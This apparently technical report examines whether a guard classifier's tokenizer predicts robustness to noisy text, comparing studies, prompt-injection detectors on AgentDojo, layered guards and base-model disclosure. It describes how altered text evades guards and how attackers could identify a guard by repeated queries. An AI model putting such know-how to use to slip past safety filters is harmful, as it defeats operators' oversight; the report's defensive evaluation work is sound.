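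Controlled experiments give some support to the claim that a particular step in a tokenizer's processing can expose a guard to one kind of text change or protect it from that change. They give very little support to the broader claim that the segmentation algorithm (BPE, WordPiece or Unigram) indicates how robust the guard is in general, meaning how well it keeps its accuracy when a text is altered without changing its meaning.

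### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Two published models usually differ in training data, size and architecture as well as tokenizer, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Altıntaş and colleagues built the 14 TokSuite models to remove the other differences. The models share an architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the embedding table. The researchers trained each one for the same number of steps on text from the same collection in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. They also gave any token that appears in more than one vocabulary the same starting embedding in each model.

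The test consists of easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated 40 of them into the other four languages and wrote altered versions with changes that occur in real text, including typing mistakes, scanning errors and missing spaces. With additional questions on mathematics and science, there are 4,941 items. The score is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

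relative drop = (accuracy on original text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on original text

A model that answers 90% of the original questions and 72% of the altered ones has a relative drop of 0.20.

The next table gives the drops under ordinary noise, averaged over 13 tests in the five languages.

| Segmentation method | Number of tokenizers | Relative drop under noise |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 9 | 0.18 to 0.25 |
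| Unigram | 2 | 0.22 (Gemma-2) and 0.23 (XGLM) |
| WordPiece | 1 | 0.24 (mBERT) |
| Bytes | 1 | 0.18 (ByT5) |
| TokenMonster's own method | 1 | 0.18 |

Altıntaş and colleagues single out TokenMonster and ByT5 as the most robust. TokenMonster is clearly ahead across all types of change combined, with an average drop of 0.17. ByT5's average drop is 0.22, better than nine other models but level with three. Under noise, both tie with Comma, an ordinary BPE tokenizer with 64,000 entries.

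Both results have plausible explanations. A wrong letter changes only a byte or two of ByT5's input. TokenMonster looks ahead before choosing a split and limits how many ways the same word can be tokenized. For example, many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a leading space, but TokenMonster does not. The researchers suspect that this consistency explains its lead, but they did not test this separately. None of the open guards in the earlier table of base models uses either method.

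### Why the results do not rank the algorithms

The table contains only one WordPiece tokenizer, from multilingual BERT (mBERT), so it can't show that WordPiece is less robust than BPE. That tokenizer also replaces some unfamiliar words with an "unknown" token and collapses repeated spaces, while the nine BPE tokenizers fall back on bytes for unfamiliar characters. Any of these differences could account for mBERT's slightly larger drop.

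Unigram may also have only one representative. Google's paper on Gemma 2 describes the tokenizer as Unigram, but the Hugging Face implementation specifies BPE, and Altıntaş and colleagues note the conflict.

The BPE tokenizers range from the joint best result to the worst. Among the 12 tokenizers that use BPE, Unigram or WordPiece, the algorithm accounts for about 11% of the variance in the noise scores (12% if Gemma-2 counts as BPE). Assigning the same three labels at random would account for 2/11 of the variance on average, or 18%, so the algorithm's name predicts these scores no better than a random label would.

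Chance in training also matters. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the model with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer three times from different random starting values, and its average drop over all types of change was 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. All the tokenizers in the suite except TokenMonster have average drops between 0.22 and 0.27.

The researchers report that most of the differences they discuss are statistically significant. Their tests compare individual tokenizers on this set of questions, so they can support a claim that Comma's tokenizer did better than Aya's. A claim about WordPiece tokenizers in general would need a sample of them. The researchers acknowledge that real tokenizers differ in too many ways at once for them to attribute the results to any single design choice.

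### Where one processing step did matter

The best evidence for the narrow version comes from text in decorative Unicode characters, which look like ordinary letters but have different codes. XGLM had a relative drop of 0.11 on these questions, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for the other 13 models. Its tokenizer applies NFKC, a standard Unicode rule that converts many decorative characters to plain ones, before splitting the text.

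The Unigram algorithm alone does not explain XGLM's result. The paper also lists the Gemma-2 tokenizer as Unigram, but that tokenizer does not apply XGLM's normalisation rule, and its model had a drop of 0.57. The relevant information is in the `normalizer` section of the tokenizer file, so knowing only the algorithm could mislead an assessor. An operator can get the effect of such a rule by normalising text before it reaches any guard.

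The protection was also very specific. A more detailed breakdown separates the styles that NFKC removes from a second group of styling changes, most of which it leaves in place. XGLM had the smallest average drop on the first group, at 0.09, and the largest on the second, at 0.53. Calling XGLM's tokenizer robust would be a poor summary of these figures, but both are quite predictable from what the normaliser does.

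### The same tokenizer in different models

If the tokenizer determined robustness, models with the same tokenizer should be similarly robust. Altıntaş and colleagues tested this by training models of three sizes with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer.

| Parameters | Drop under English noise | Drop under non-English noise | Average over all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
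| 7 billion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The researchers conclude that tokenizer design matters more than size, and the last column partly supports this. They acknowledge that noise is an exception, and it is a large one. Changing the size moved the drop under English noise from 0.20 to 0.09, almost the same range as changing the tokenizer across all 14 models of one size (0.19 to 0.10).

They also tested published models that use some of the same tokenizers. This comparison is less controlled, because the models also differ in training, but it is closer to what an assessor of a deployed guard faces.

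| Tokenizer | Average drop in the controlled model | Average drops of published models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.17 (six models) |
| Gemma-2 | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.17 (three models) |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.21 (six models) |

The three tokenizers have the same score in the controlled experiment, yet the published Qwen models lose less accuracy than most of the Llama models. The model family may therefore help predict robustness, but the tokenizer doesn't seem to be the reason in this comparison. The difference could come from the amount or variety of training data.

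Taking bytes as input did not guarantee robustness either. The published models BLT and Bolmo take bytes as input and learn to group them into larger units. Bolmo's smaller version dropped by 0.23 under English noise, more than any of the 14 controlled models. An assessor would have been wrong to expect ByT5's results from the term "byte-level" in its documentation.

A relative drop can also mislead someone choosing or testing a guard, because it ignores the model's starting accuracy. TokenMonster's model had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, at 76%, compared with 88% for the Qwen-3 model. Multiplying these averages by the share each model kept gives roughly 63% for TokenMonster and 65% for Qwen-3 on altered text, though this is an approximation because the averages cover different mixes of questions. Similarly, a guard that catches 90% of harmful texts and loses a fifth of that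 under noise still catches 72%, slightly more than the 71% caught by a guard that starts at 75% and loses a twentieth.

### How noise separates models

A second study, *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), tested how quickly nine embedding models get worse as noise increases. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An encoder guard does something comparable before its classification head produces a score. The researchers deleted random words or replaced random characters, at rates of up to 50%, and measured how well the models' similarity ratings still agreed with people's.

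They fitted a decay rate, k, to each model's results. For these models the curve is close to

quality kept = e^(−kε)

where ε is the share of words or characters affected. A higher k means that quality falls faster.

| Measure | Words deleted | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate, nine embedding models | 1.41 to 1.57 | 5.68 to 8.70 |
| Quality kept at a 10% noise rate | 87% to 89% | 51% to 63% |
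| Variance explained by model identity, embedding models | 14% | 60% |
| Variance explained by model identity, 18 LLMs | 0.7% | 4.6% |

The formula is only approximate for character noise. At k = 8.70, it predicts that a model keeps 42% of its quality at a 10% noise rate, but the worst of the nine models kept 51%.

The variance figures measure how much of the variation in responses depends on the model rather than the text it received. The nine embedding models behave almost interchangeably under word noise, but knowing the model helps a great deal in predicting the response under character noise. These figures don't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because "model identity" also covers size, training and everything else about a model.

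The pattern is much weaker for LLMs, which generative guards are usually built on. Tao and colleagues measured how far noise shifted each LLM's next-token probabilities, and model identity explained only 4.6% of the variance under character noise. They warn that the LLM and embedding figures use different scales and are not directly comparable, so the 60% figure should not be quoted for guards in general.

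### What one wrong letter does to the tokens

Tao and colleagues attribute the difference between word and character noise to re-segmentation. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the neighbouring ones unchanged, but changing a letter makes the tokenizer split the whole word again, often into pieces largely unrelated to the original ones.

The invented BPE vocabulary from the "replaying" example splits the correctly spelled word into two tokens, re + playing. If a typist hits "k" instead of "l", the merges that build "play" no longer apply, and "repkaying" becomes re + p + k + ay + ing. This change takes four token edits (one replacement and three insertions), while deleting the whole word would take two.

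In the study, one character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, and one word deletion changed 1.0 to 1.7. At a 10% noise rate, character noise changed 6 to 10 times as many tokens as word noise. This gap is larger partly because the study applied the 10% rate to characters in one condition and to words in the other. If each letter has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.9⁵ chance, or about 41%, of containing at least one error. Character noise therefore damages roughly four times as many five-letter words as word noise does, before counting any effect of re-segmentation.

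Another experiment varied the disturbance more gradually by grouping the corrupted characters into blocks of up to 12 while keeping their overall share fixed. As the blocks grew, the spread between the models' results (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. This fits the re-segmentation account, but longer blocks also damaged fewer words, which could itself have narrowed the spread.

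The number of changed tokens is only part of the explanation. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that disturbed the same number of tokens, a word edit shifted a model's representation about three times as far as a character edit. Losing a word usually removes meaning, but a model can often recover a misspelt word.

### Models that share a tokenizer

The most direct support for the tokenizer's role in robustness comes from comparing groups of embedding models. Under character noise, the spread was 14.2% across all nine models, but 5.6% among the MiniLM models and 8.6% among those with BERT's WordPiece tokenizer. Tao and colleagues conclude that holding the tokenizer fixed roughly halves the variation.

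However, the models grouped together share more than a tokenizer. The only two MiniLM models in the set differ in depth but share a design and kind of training, so one would expect their decay rates, 8.38 and 8.34, to be close whatever tokenizer they used. The MiniLM models also use BERT's vocabulary, so the two groups do not really differ in tokenizer. Across the MiniLM, BGE and E5 models, which all have this vocabulary, the rates run from 7.21 to 8.70, about half the full range.

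The comparison between tokenizers also counts against the theory that models are less robust when noise disrupts their tokens more. GTR-T5, the only one of the nine models with a Unigram tokenizer, had the most disrupted token sequences at a 10% character noise rate, with 0.86 edits per original token compared with 0.72 for WordPiece. Yet it also had the slowest decay, at 5.68. An assessor therefore can't rank models' robustness by how badly noise disrupts their tokens. This result doesn't show that Unigram is more robust, since it comes from a single model that also has a different architecture.

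The LLM results show the same difficulty more clearly. Across the 18 models, a 10% character noise rate shifted the next-token probabilities by 0.241 to 0.363 on the study's measure, where 0 means no change. The seven Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer and a family, yet they range from 0.266 to 0.363, which covers about 80% of the whole range. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.266 before further training to follow instructions and 0.318 after it. A guard is also a further-trained version of its base model, so an assessor should expect changes of this kind.

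One comparison isolates the effect of tokenization fairly well, though only for characters versus word pieces. Tao and colleagues gave the same further training to CANINE, which reads single characters, and to three models that read word pieces. At a 10% character noise rate, CANINE kept 70% of its quality, while the others kept 49% to 55%. Under word noise, all four kept 85% to 90%. CANINE's original training differed from the others', but its advantage appeared only under character noise, so tokenization is the likely cause.

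### How training changes robustness

Tao and colleagues attribute the close agreement under word noise to the models' training objective. Embedding models usually go through contrastive training, which rewards placing texts with related meanings close together. The researchers measured eight encoders with quite different original training, including BERT, DeBERTa and the encoder half of T5, before and after identical contrastive training.

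| Measure, eight encoders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rates under word noise | 2.1 to 9.7 | 1.41 to 1.57 |
| Spread under word noise | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Spread under character noise | 29.7% | 13.0% |

The recipe used 50,000 sentence pairs and 5,000 steps, a small amount of training compared with that of the base models, and it changed no tokenizer. Even under character noise, where tokenizers should matter most, this training removed more than half of the differences between the models.

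Models with the same tokenizer can differ widely in robustness. The original BERT models, without contrastive training, had decay rates of 12.91 and 24.21 under character noise. BGE and E5, which are built on BERT and use its vocabulary, had rates from 7.21 to 8.70. The original models were never trained to judge similarity, so this comparison exaggerates the difference an assessor would see in practice. Still, an assessor who identified BERT's tokenizer and relied on a robustness figure for the original model would badly misjudge the robustness of BGE or E5.

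Guard developers train their models on labelled safe and unsafe texts instead of contrastive pairs. This training might make guards more alike, less alike or neither, and we can't tell which from the embedding results.

Developers can also use noise-augmented training, which adds random errors to some of the examples so that the model learns to treat damaged text like the original. Tao and colleagues trained two versions of BERT-base. For one of them, they replaced half the sentence pairs with pairs of a clean text and its noisy copy. The decay rate under character noise was 8.4 for the standard version and 6.2 for the augmented one. Mixing several kinds of noise brought it to 5.8. The range across the nine published models was 5.68 to 8.70, so training moved one model across most of that range without changing its tokenizer.

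The study's headline improvement of up to 19% on classification tasks is a gain of 19 percentage points for one model on one task at the highest noise rate. The table gives accuracy with standard training and then with noise-augmented training.

| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters replaced | 30% of characters replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, news topics | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
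| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sentiment | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, news topics | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sentiment | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

Noise-augmented training helped all four at the 30% rate, at which about five in six five-letter words contain an error. In the second and third rows, it reduced accuracy at every lower rate tested, including on clean text. The paper says augmentation preserves clean accuracy, which is true of the two rows it highlights. For a guard that mostly reads clean text, a loss of three or four points could easily outweigh better results on badly damaged text.

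Augmentation also made it harder to predict one model's robustness from another's. Across a panel of LLMs, it reduced the average effect of character noise from 0.30 to 0.17 but raised the spread between models from 4.9% to about 12%. If some guard developers use augmentation and others don't, a shared tokenizer will be even less useful for predicting how two guards compare in robustness.

### Errors that carry over between classifiers

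Assessors worry about deliberately altered texts as well as random noise. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared 63 classifiers of news topics and film reviews to examine whether altered texts that fool one classifier also fool another. MITRE's argument about stand-in models depends on this transfer between classifiers.

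In their main comparison on news topics, altered texts that fooled one classifier were more likely to fool another with the same kind of architecture. The rate was 40% to 45% for matching architectures and 17% to 39% for different ones. Even when the architectures matched, more than half of the texts that fooled the first classifier did not fool the second.

Yuan and colleagues then varied one factor at a time and found that the form of tokenization affected the carry-over more than architecture did. With one method of altering the news texts, changing the form of tokenization reduced the carry-over by 28.6 percentage points on average, and changing the architecture reduced it by 19.7. With another method, the reductions were only 3.0 and 1.8 points. Tokenization also had the larger effect for the film reviews.

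This is the strongest historical support for paying attention to tokenization, but the study compared whole words, word pieces and single characters. BPE, WordPiece and Unigram all produce word pieces, and the study put BERT (WordPiece), RoBERTa (BPE) and ALBERT (Unigram) in one class. Its results therefore suggest that a character-level guard may fail on different texts from a word-piece guard, but they don't show whether two word-piece guards with different algorithms would also differ in this way. Most of the 63 classifiers also used older, smaller networks than current guards do.

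### From these experiments to a deployed guard

Neither of the two main studies tested guard classifiers or adversarial attacks. TokSuite's models answer trivia questions, and Tao and colleagues' models rate similarity, predict text or classify news and film reviews. Both studies measure average performance under changes not chosen to cause a particular error.

Average robustness is less informative when an adversary can keep trying. Suppose random changes cause one guard to miss a harmful text 1% of the time and another 2% of the time. If someone makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, for the first guard and 87% for the second. After 500 attempts, it is above 99% for both. A modest difference between tokenizers under random noise could therefore disappear against a persistent adversary. It could also grow if the adversary knew of a weakness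 that only one of the tokenizers had.

Accuracy also combines misses and false alarms, which a guard's operator would want to measure separately. A guard that flags every misspelt message as unsafe would lose accuracy on noisy text by raising an intolerable number of false alarms, while one that passes every misspelt message would lose accuracy by letting harmful text through. An assessor needs the miss rate on altered harmful texts and the false-alarm rate on harmless texts altered in the same way.

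If noise makes a request unintelligible to the LLM behind the guard, the guard's failure to flag it may have no consequence. A fair test would therefore include only altered texts that the LLM still understands, so the result would depend on the whole product, not just the guard's tokenizer.

Comparing the two larger Prompt Guard models can't answer the question either, because Meta changed their tokenization and training together. Meta's decision to modify the tokenizer does suggest that its developers thought tokenization caused at least some weaknesses.

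TokSuite's public models would allow a more direct test. A research group could fine-tune all 14 into guards with the same labelled texts, set each guard's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on harmless text, and compare miss rates before and after the test texts are altered. Repeating the fine-tuning from several random starting points would show how much of the difference is due to chance. To draw conclusions about tokenizer algorithms, the group would also need to train several WordPiece and Unigram tokenizers on the same text, with the same vocabulary size and normalisation. If guards whose tokenizers share an algorithm then failed on the same altered texts, and guards with other algorithms did not, identifying the algorithm would help predict a guard's failures.

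## Choosing a protection model with this knowledge

Until someone runs that experiment, an operator can use knowledge of a guard's base model and tokenizer to decide what to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

Knowing the base model is most useful for predicting which languages a guard will handle well. Meta attributes the weaker multilingual results of the smaller Prompt Guard 2 to its base, DeBERTa-v3-xsmall, which has no multilingual version. On translated prompts, the smaller model scored 0.942 for ranking attacks above benign prompts (1 is perfect), while the larger model, which has a multilingual base, scored 0.995. An operator who finds an English-only base but has customers in several languages should test those languages first.

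The `normalizer` section of the tokenizer file lists the character changes that the tokenizer undoes, so the operator can focus noise testing on the changes it leaves in place. Typing mistakes need testing with any tokenizer, because normalisers don't correct spelling.

Weaknesses published for one guard are harder to generalize to another. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on texts that break the published rules of fields such as finance and law. The first Llama Guard caught 13.5% of the unsafe finance texts. Aegis Defensive, which NVIDIA trained from Llama Guard and which should have the same tokenizer, caught 60.9%.

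Newer versions aren't always better. Llama Guard 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 have base models that share a tokenizer. Llama Guard 3 caught more of the unsafe social-media messages than Llama Guard 2 (49.4% versus 36.3%) but fewer of the unsafe texts about European data-protection law (24.5% versus 60.2%). If a related guard has a reported weakness, the operator should test whether the candidate guard shares it before rejecting the candidate.

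### Prompt-attack detectors with DeBERTa bases

Choosing a guard by family would make sense if guards with related base models performed alike. Meta's comparison of prompt-attack detectors tests this well, because at least five of the six detectors are probably built on DeBERTa-v3. The comparison uses AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks in which the data an agent reads may contain planted instructions.

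Chennabasappa and colleagues ran the detectors on recorded runs from ten agent models. If a detector flagged a run in which the attack had succeeded, they counted the attack as prevented. If it flagged a harmless run in which the agent had completed its task, they counted the task as lost. They set each detector's threshold so that these false alarms reduced utility, the share of tasks completed, by 3%.

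| Detector | Base model | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | mDeBERTa-v3-base | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | 78.4% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | mDeBERTa-v3-base | 67.6% |
| Protect AI's detector | DeBERTa-v3-base | 22.2% |
| deepset's detector | DeBERTa-v3-base | 13.5% |

Meta's card gives only company names for the last two detectors, so their base models are taken from the cards for the most likely candidates, Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* and deepset's *deberta-v3-base-injection*. Meta may have tested an earlier version of Protect AI's detector.

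The best detector in this family prevented six times as many attacks as the worst, so model family is a poor basis for choosing a detector. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the smallest model came second. That model also started from the same English vocabulary as the two weakest.

According to Meta's model card, both Prompt Guard 2 models use a modified tokenizer, but Meta hasn't published a separate measurement of its effect. The modification may have helped, but it can't account for most of the gap, because Prompt Guard 1 doesn't have it and still prevented three times as many attacks as Protect AI's detector. Meta attributes the improvement in version 2 mainly to a new training objective.

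False alarms probably explain much of Protect AI's low score. Protect AI reports that its detector caught 99.74% of injections in a test on 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't trained on, with a precision of 91.59% and an accuracy of 95.25%. These figures imply that the detector flagged about 9.3% of harmless prompts. An agent's run contains several messages, and at that rate a harmless run with five would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. To keep the loss of utility to 3%, Meta would have had to set a much stricter threshold, at which the detector would miss many attacks.

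Training data may explain deepset's score. Based on the training log, the model appears to have been trained on only about 550 examples, and deepset says that the dataset is based on the assumption that legitimate requests are questions or keyword searches. The emails and web pages that an agent reads are neither questions nor keyword searches.

The threshold also greatly affects a single model's results. In another test on the same recordings, Prompt Guard 2 86M cut successful attacks by 57% at a setting that reduced utility by 1.5%, which is 24 percentage points below its result in the table.

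Meta tested its own product against competitors, using one type of attack that suits a detector of explicit override instructions. The runs were recorded, so the attacker couldn't adapt to the detector. The exact ranking might change in another test, but if model family determined performance, detectors from the same family should not differ this much in any test.

Qwen models also vary widely. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) compared several of them as guards for one of Uber's customer-facing agents. Qwen2.5-3B approved 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set, while Qwen3-30B-A3B approved 99% to 100%, although the two have nearly identical tokenizers. The larger model was somewhat more lenient, approving 15% of attacks compared with 11%, but that hardly accounts for the difference on legitimate requests.

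### Whether two guards fail together

An operator may run two guards, hoping each will catch what the other misses. The benefit depends on how often both miss the same text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) traces this point to older research on redundant safety systems.

Suppose each guard misses a share p of harmful texts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then:

share missed by both = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

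If each guard misses 10% of harmful texts (p = 10%) and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of harmful texts get past both. If their errors are identical (ρ = 1), 10% get past both, because the second guard catches no harmful texts that the first misses.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures such correlations for LLM judges, models that grade other models' answers. Two judges trained from the same Qwen base with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If guards behaved the same way, two guards from the same base would both miss 4.2% to 4.5% of harmful texts in the example, and two different models would typically both miss 3.2%. Either pair would miss far fewer harmful texts than one guard alone, but far more than if their errors were independent.

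Choosing a model from a different family doesn't ensure even this modest gain, since the study found that family membership alone didn't consistently produce different errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that this is because vendors train on overlapping public data, often fine-tune the same base models and test on the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring the correlation between the models' errors, and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes.

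In Meta's tests, Chennabasappa and colleagues ran one layered system, which combined Prompt Guard 2 with AlignmentCheck. In AlignmentCheck, the much larger Llama 4 Maverick checks whether an agent's reasoning and actions still serve the user's request.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
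| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 missed 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck missed 16%. If their errors were independent, about 1.2% of all attacks would have succeeded against the two tools together. The actual rate was 1.75%, so the tools missed some of the same attacks more often than chance would predict. They differ in base model, size and what they read, so this result doesn't show whether using different tokenizers helped.

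An operator can measure how much two guards' misses overlap by running both on the same harmful texts, clean and altered, and counting the texts that both miss. A pair with different tokenizers is worth testing, but the operator should keep whichever pair has the fewest shared misses, even if their tokenizers match.

### A choice between two guards

Suppose an operator has tested two guards, with thresholds that give both the same false-alarm rate. Guard A misses 10% of clean harmful texts and 25% of noisy ones. Guard B misses 14% and 18%. If n is the share of harmful texts that are noisy, the overall miss rates are:

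A: 10% × (1 − n) + 25% × n = 10% + 15% × n

B: 14% × (1 − n) + 18% × n = 14% + 4% × n

The two are equal when n = 4/11, or about 36%.

| Noisy share of harmful texts | Misses per 1,000, guard A | Misses per 1,000, guard B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 115 | 144 |
| 36% | 154 | 154 |
| 60% | 190 | 164 |

An operator who chose B because it was "more robust" would therefore let more harmful texts through if only 10% of them were noisy. The operator needs to estimate n from the product's own traffic, including a hand-checked sample of texts that the current guard passed. Counting only flagged texts would underestimate n, because the current guard probably misses harmful texts more often when they are noisy.

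The break-even point is sensitive to measurement errors. If B really misses 12% of clean harmful texts, the point falls to 22%, and if B misses 16%, the point rises to 46%. A test with 500 clean harmful texts would estimate B's 14% miss rate only to within about three percentage points, which is too imprecise to settle a close choice. Running both guards on the same texts helps because the operator can look only at the texts on which they disagree.

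The calculation also assumes that n stays fixed, but someone who discovers that noisy texts get through more often will send more of them. For a product likely to face determined attackers, the miss rates on noisy texts deserve more weight than those texts' share of past traffic suggests.

A difference in false alarm rates can easily outweigh the difference in misses. Suppose the product receives a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and B flags 2% of the harmless ones while A flags 1%. At a noisy share of 60%, B catches 26 more harmful messages but raises 9,990 more false alarms, or about 384 for each additional harmful message it catches.

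Published results present similar choices. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a new guard, compares fifteen guards on clean texts and on two altered sets called Robust-in and Robust-out. These are the miss rates for two of them:

| Guard | Clean | Robust-in | Robust-out | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 43% | 72 ms |
| SingGuard-2B | 12% | 24% | 28% | 53 ms |

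SingGuard would miss fewer harmful texts than YuFeng if a product's noisy texts resembled Robust-out and made up more than about 12% of its harmful texts. If the noisy texts resembled Robust-in, YuFeng would miss fewer at any share. A single figure for noisy text can therefore hide which model would miss fewer harmful texts in a given product. The false-alarm rates also differed, at 3% for YuFeng and 1% for SingGuard on clean text.

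### Options for reducing misses

Replacing the guard is only one way to reduce misses on noisy text. Most of the evidence on the other options comes from models that aren't guards.

| Option | Measured benefit | False alarms and other losses | Delay and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the guard | Prompt Guard 1 to 2: attacks prevented rose from 67.6% to 81.2% | Depends on the new threshold | 92.4 ms for both 86M versions; new tests needed |
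| Normalise the input | Decorative characters: accuracy loss of 11% with one normalising tokenizer, 51% to 61% with others | Can change legitimate text | Simple text replacement; rules need maintenance |
| Retrain with noise | One BERT model: decay rate under character noise fell from 8.4 to 6.2 | Up to 4 points of clean accuracy in tests on LLM classifiers | No extra delay per text; training and new tests |
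| Use character- or byte-level input | At 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its quality and word-piece models 49% to 55% | Unknown for guards | Longer sequences; probably a new guard |
| Combine guards | AlignmentCheck added to Prompt Guard 2: successful attacks fell from 7.5% to 1.75% | Tasks completed fell from 47.0% to 42.7% | Two models to run and maintain |

Normalising the input is usually the easiest option to try first, and it can change which guard is better. In the invented example, if normalising removed more than 47% of the extra misses that noise causes for guard A, A would miss fewer noisy texts than B does without normalising, and would be the better choice whatever share of the texts is noisy. A fair comparison would also normalise the text for B, since B may improve too.

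Normalising text can change its meaning. For example, NFKC turns "x²" into "x2" in a mathematical question. If the guard receives the normalised text and the LLM receives the original, they may also interpret it differently. Sending the normalised text to both avoids this mismatch, as long as the changes are acceptable for the product.

Replacing a guard with a newer version can require changes to the software that uses it. Prompt Guard 2 has two labels where the first version had three, so software that uses the "injection" label needs changing, even though Meta calls the new version a "drop-in replacement". Thresholds also need resetting, because a score of 0.9 can mean different things in different versions. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between guards' confidence and their accuracy. On one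 set of harmful prompts, the average gap was 68.1 percentage points for the first Llama Guard, 30.3 for the second and 8.8 for the third.

Retraining can also address errors unrelated to noise. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on examples from the application, and deepset suggests retraining its detector with legitimate requests if it flags too many of them. However, the retraining may have to be repeated. Pal and colleagues found that a fine-tuned classifier did well on agents in its training data but worse on new ones, and needed retraining when an agent's permitted tasks changed.

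Character- or byte-level input is the hardest option to adopt, because none of the open guards in the earlier table of base models uses it. At about four characters per token, a text that fills a 512-token window would need about 2,000 positions in a byte-level model. This increases computation unless the model shortens the sequence internally.

If either of two guards can block a text, combining them increases false alarms as well as catches. Two guards that each flag 1% of harmless texts would together flag nearly 2% if their errors were independent. The total delay is that of the slower guard if they run in parallel, or the sum of both delays if they run in sequence. In an example log from Meta, AlignmentCheck took 0.9 seconds for one step of an agent's run and 1.5 seconds for another, while Prompt Guard 2 took less than 0.1 seconds.

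Model size isn't a reliable guide to delay. In Uber's tests, Qwen3-8B had a median delay of 170 milliseconds and Qwen3-30B-A3B only 95, because the larger model activates only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Pal and colleagues also found that closed models accessed through external APIs couldn't consistently meet the team's 100-millisecond limit.

With a generative guard, the operator can also rewrite the instructions without changing the model. Pal and colleagues gave their guard a list of permitted tasks instead of a general description of the agent. The share of disallowed messages that it approved fell from 25.0% to 9.9%, while false alarms stayed at about 3.7%. Revising the list after studying the errors reduced the share to 4.7%. The comparison favours the list somewhat, because the researchers used the same list to label the test messages. Still, the results changed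 substantially with the same base model and tokenizer.

### Publishing or withholding the base model

Suppliers disagree about how much to reveal. Disclosure lets a buyer compare file hashes, check which languages the base model covers, test the guard on private data and choose a threshold before signing a contract.

Open weights also make independent testing easier. Meta limited its AgentDojo comparison to detectors with open weights because it had to adjust their thresholds. Liu and colleagues left out closed moderation services because they couldn't interpret the scores as probabilities. Kang and colleagues included closed services but compared only final decisions, since some services didn't return scores. Buyers of closed guards therefore have less outside evidence to rely on. Chennabasappa and colleagues argue that open guard software lets defenders share rules and detectors, as they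 already do with open network security tools. Meta publishes such software, so it has an interest in that argument.

The argument for secrecy is that an attacker with a copy of the guard can test attacks on it as often as they like, unseen by the operator. Without a copy, the attacker has to send test inputs to the live service, where the operator can log them, limit their number and close the account. In the model card for Prompt Guard 2, Meta acknowledges the danger of attacks designed specifically to get past the model.

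The identification experiments weaken this defence most for guards that are public models or close derivatives of them. Xi's audit took roughly 100 requests, and the most accurate test by Chen and colleagues took 700 queries per classifier. At one query per second, 700 queries take less than 12 minutes. A limit of 100 queries a day per account would extend that to a week, giving the operator time to notice, but it may not stop someone with several accounts.

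The experiments provide much less evidence about privately trained guards. AP-Test requires a copy of each candidate guard, and Xi's method requires token counts that most moderation services don't return. Secrecy may therefore keep such a guard's identity hidden for longer. But an attacker can still learn by trial and error on the live service without identifying the base model.

Knowing the base model helps an attacker less than having a copy of the guard. Yuan and colleagues found that texts altered to fool one classifier often fail to fool another, even when both have the same architecture. Keeping the base model secret therefore has less benefit, and disclosing it carries less risk.

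If a guard's base model is public, it seems better for the supplier to tell customers the base model, version and tokenizer hash. The supplier can do this under contract and still keep thresholds, custom rules and private test texts confidential, because an attacker can't download those from a public repository. Buyers should choose a guard whose miss rate they could accept even if attackers knew its base model.

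### What the assessment report should record

An assessment report should state the most specific identity that the evidence supports and list what remains unknown. This invented record is for a hosted service that claims to run Prompt Guard 2:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Level of identity | Named guard: Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M |
| Not established | Commit, threshold and treatment of long texts |
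| Evidence | Supplier's written statement; same label as a local copy on all 90 short test texts |
| Confidence | High that it is this guard or a close derivative; moderate that it is Meta's unmodified release |
| Date | Documents saved and tests run on 5 October 2026 |
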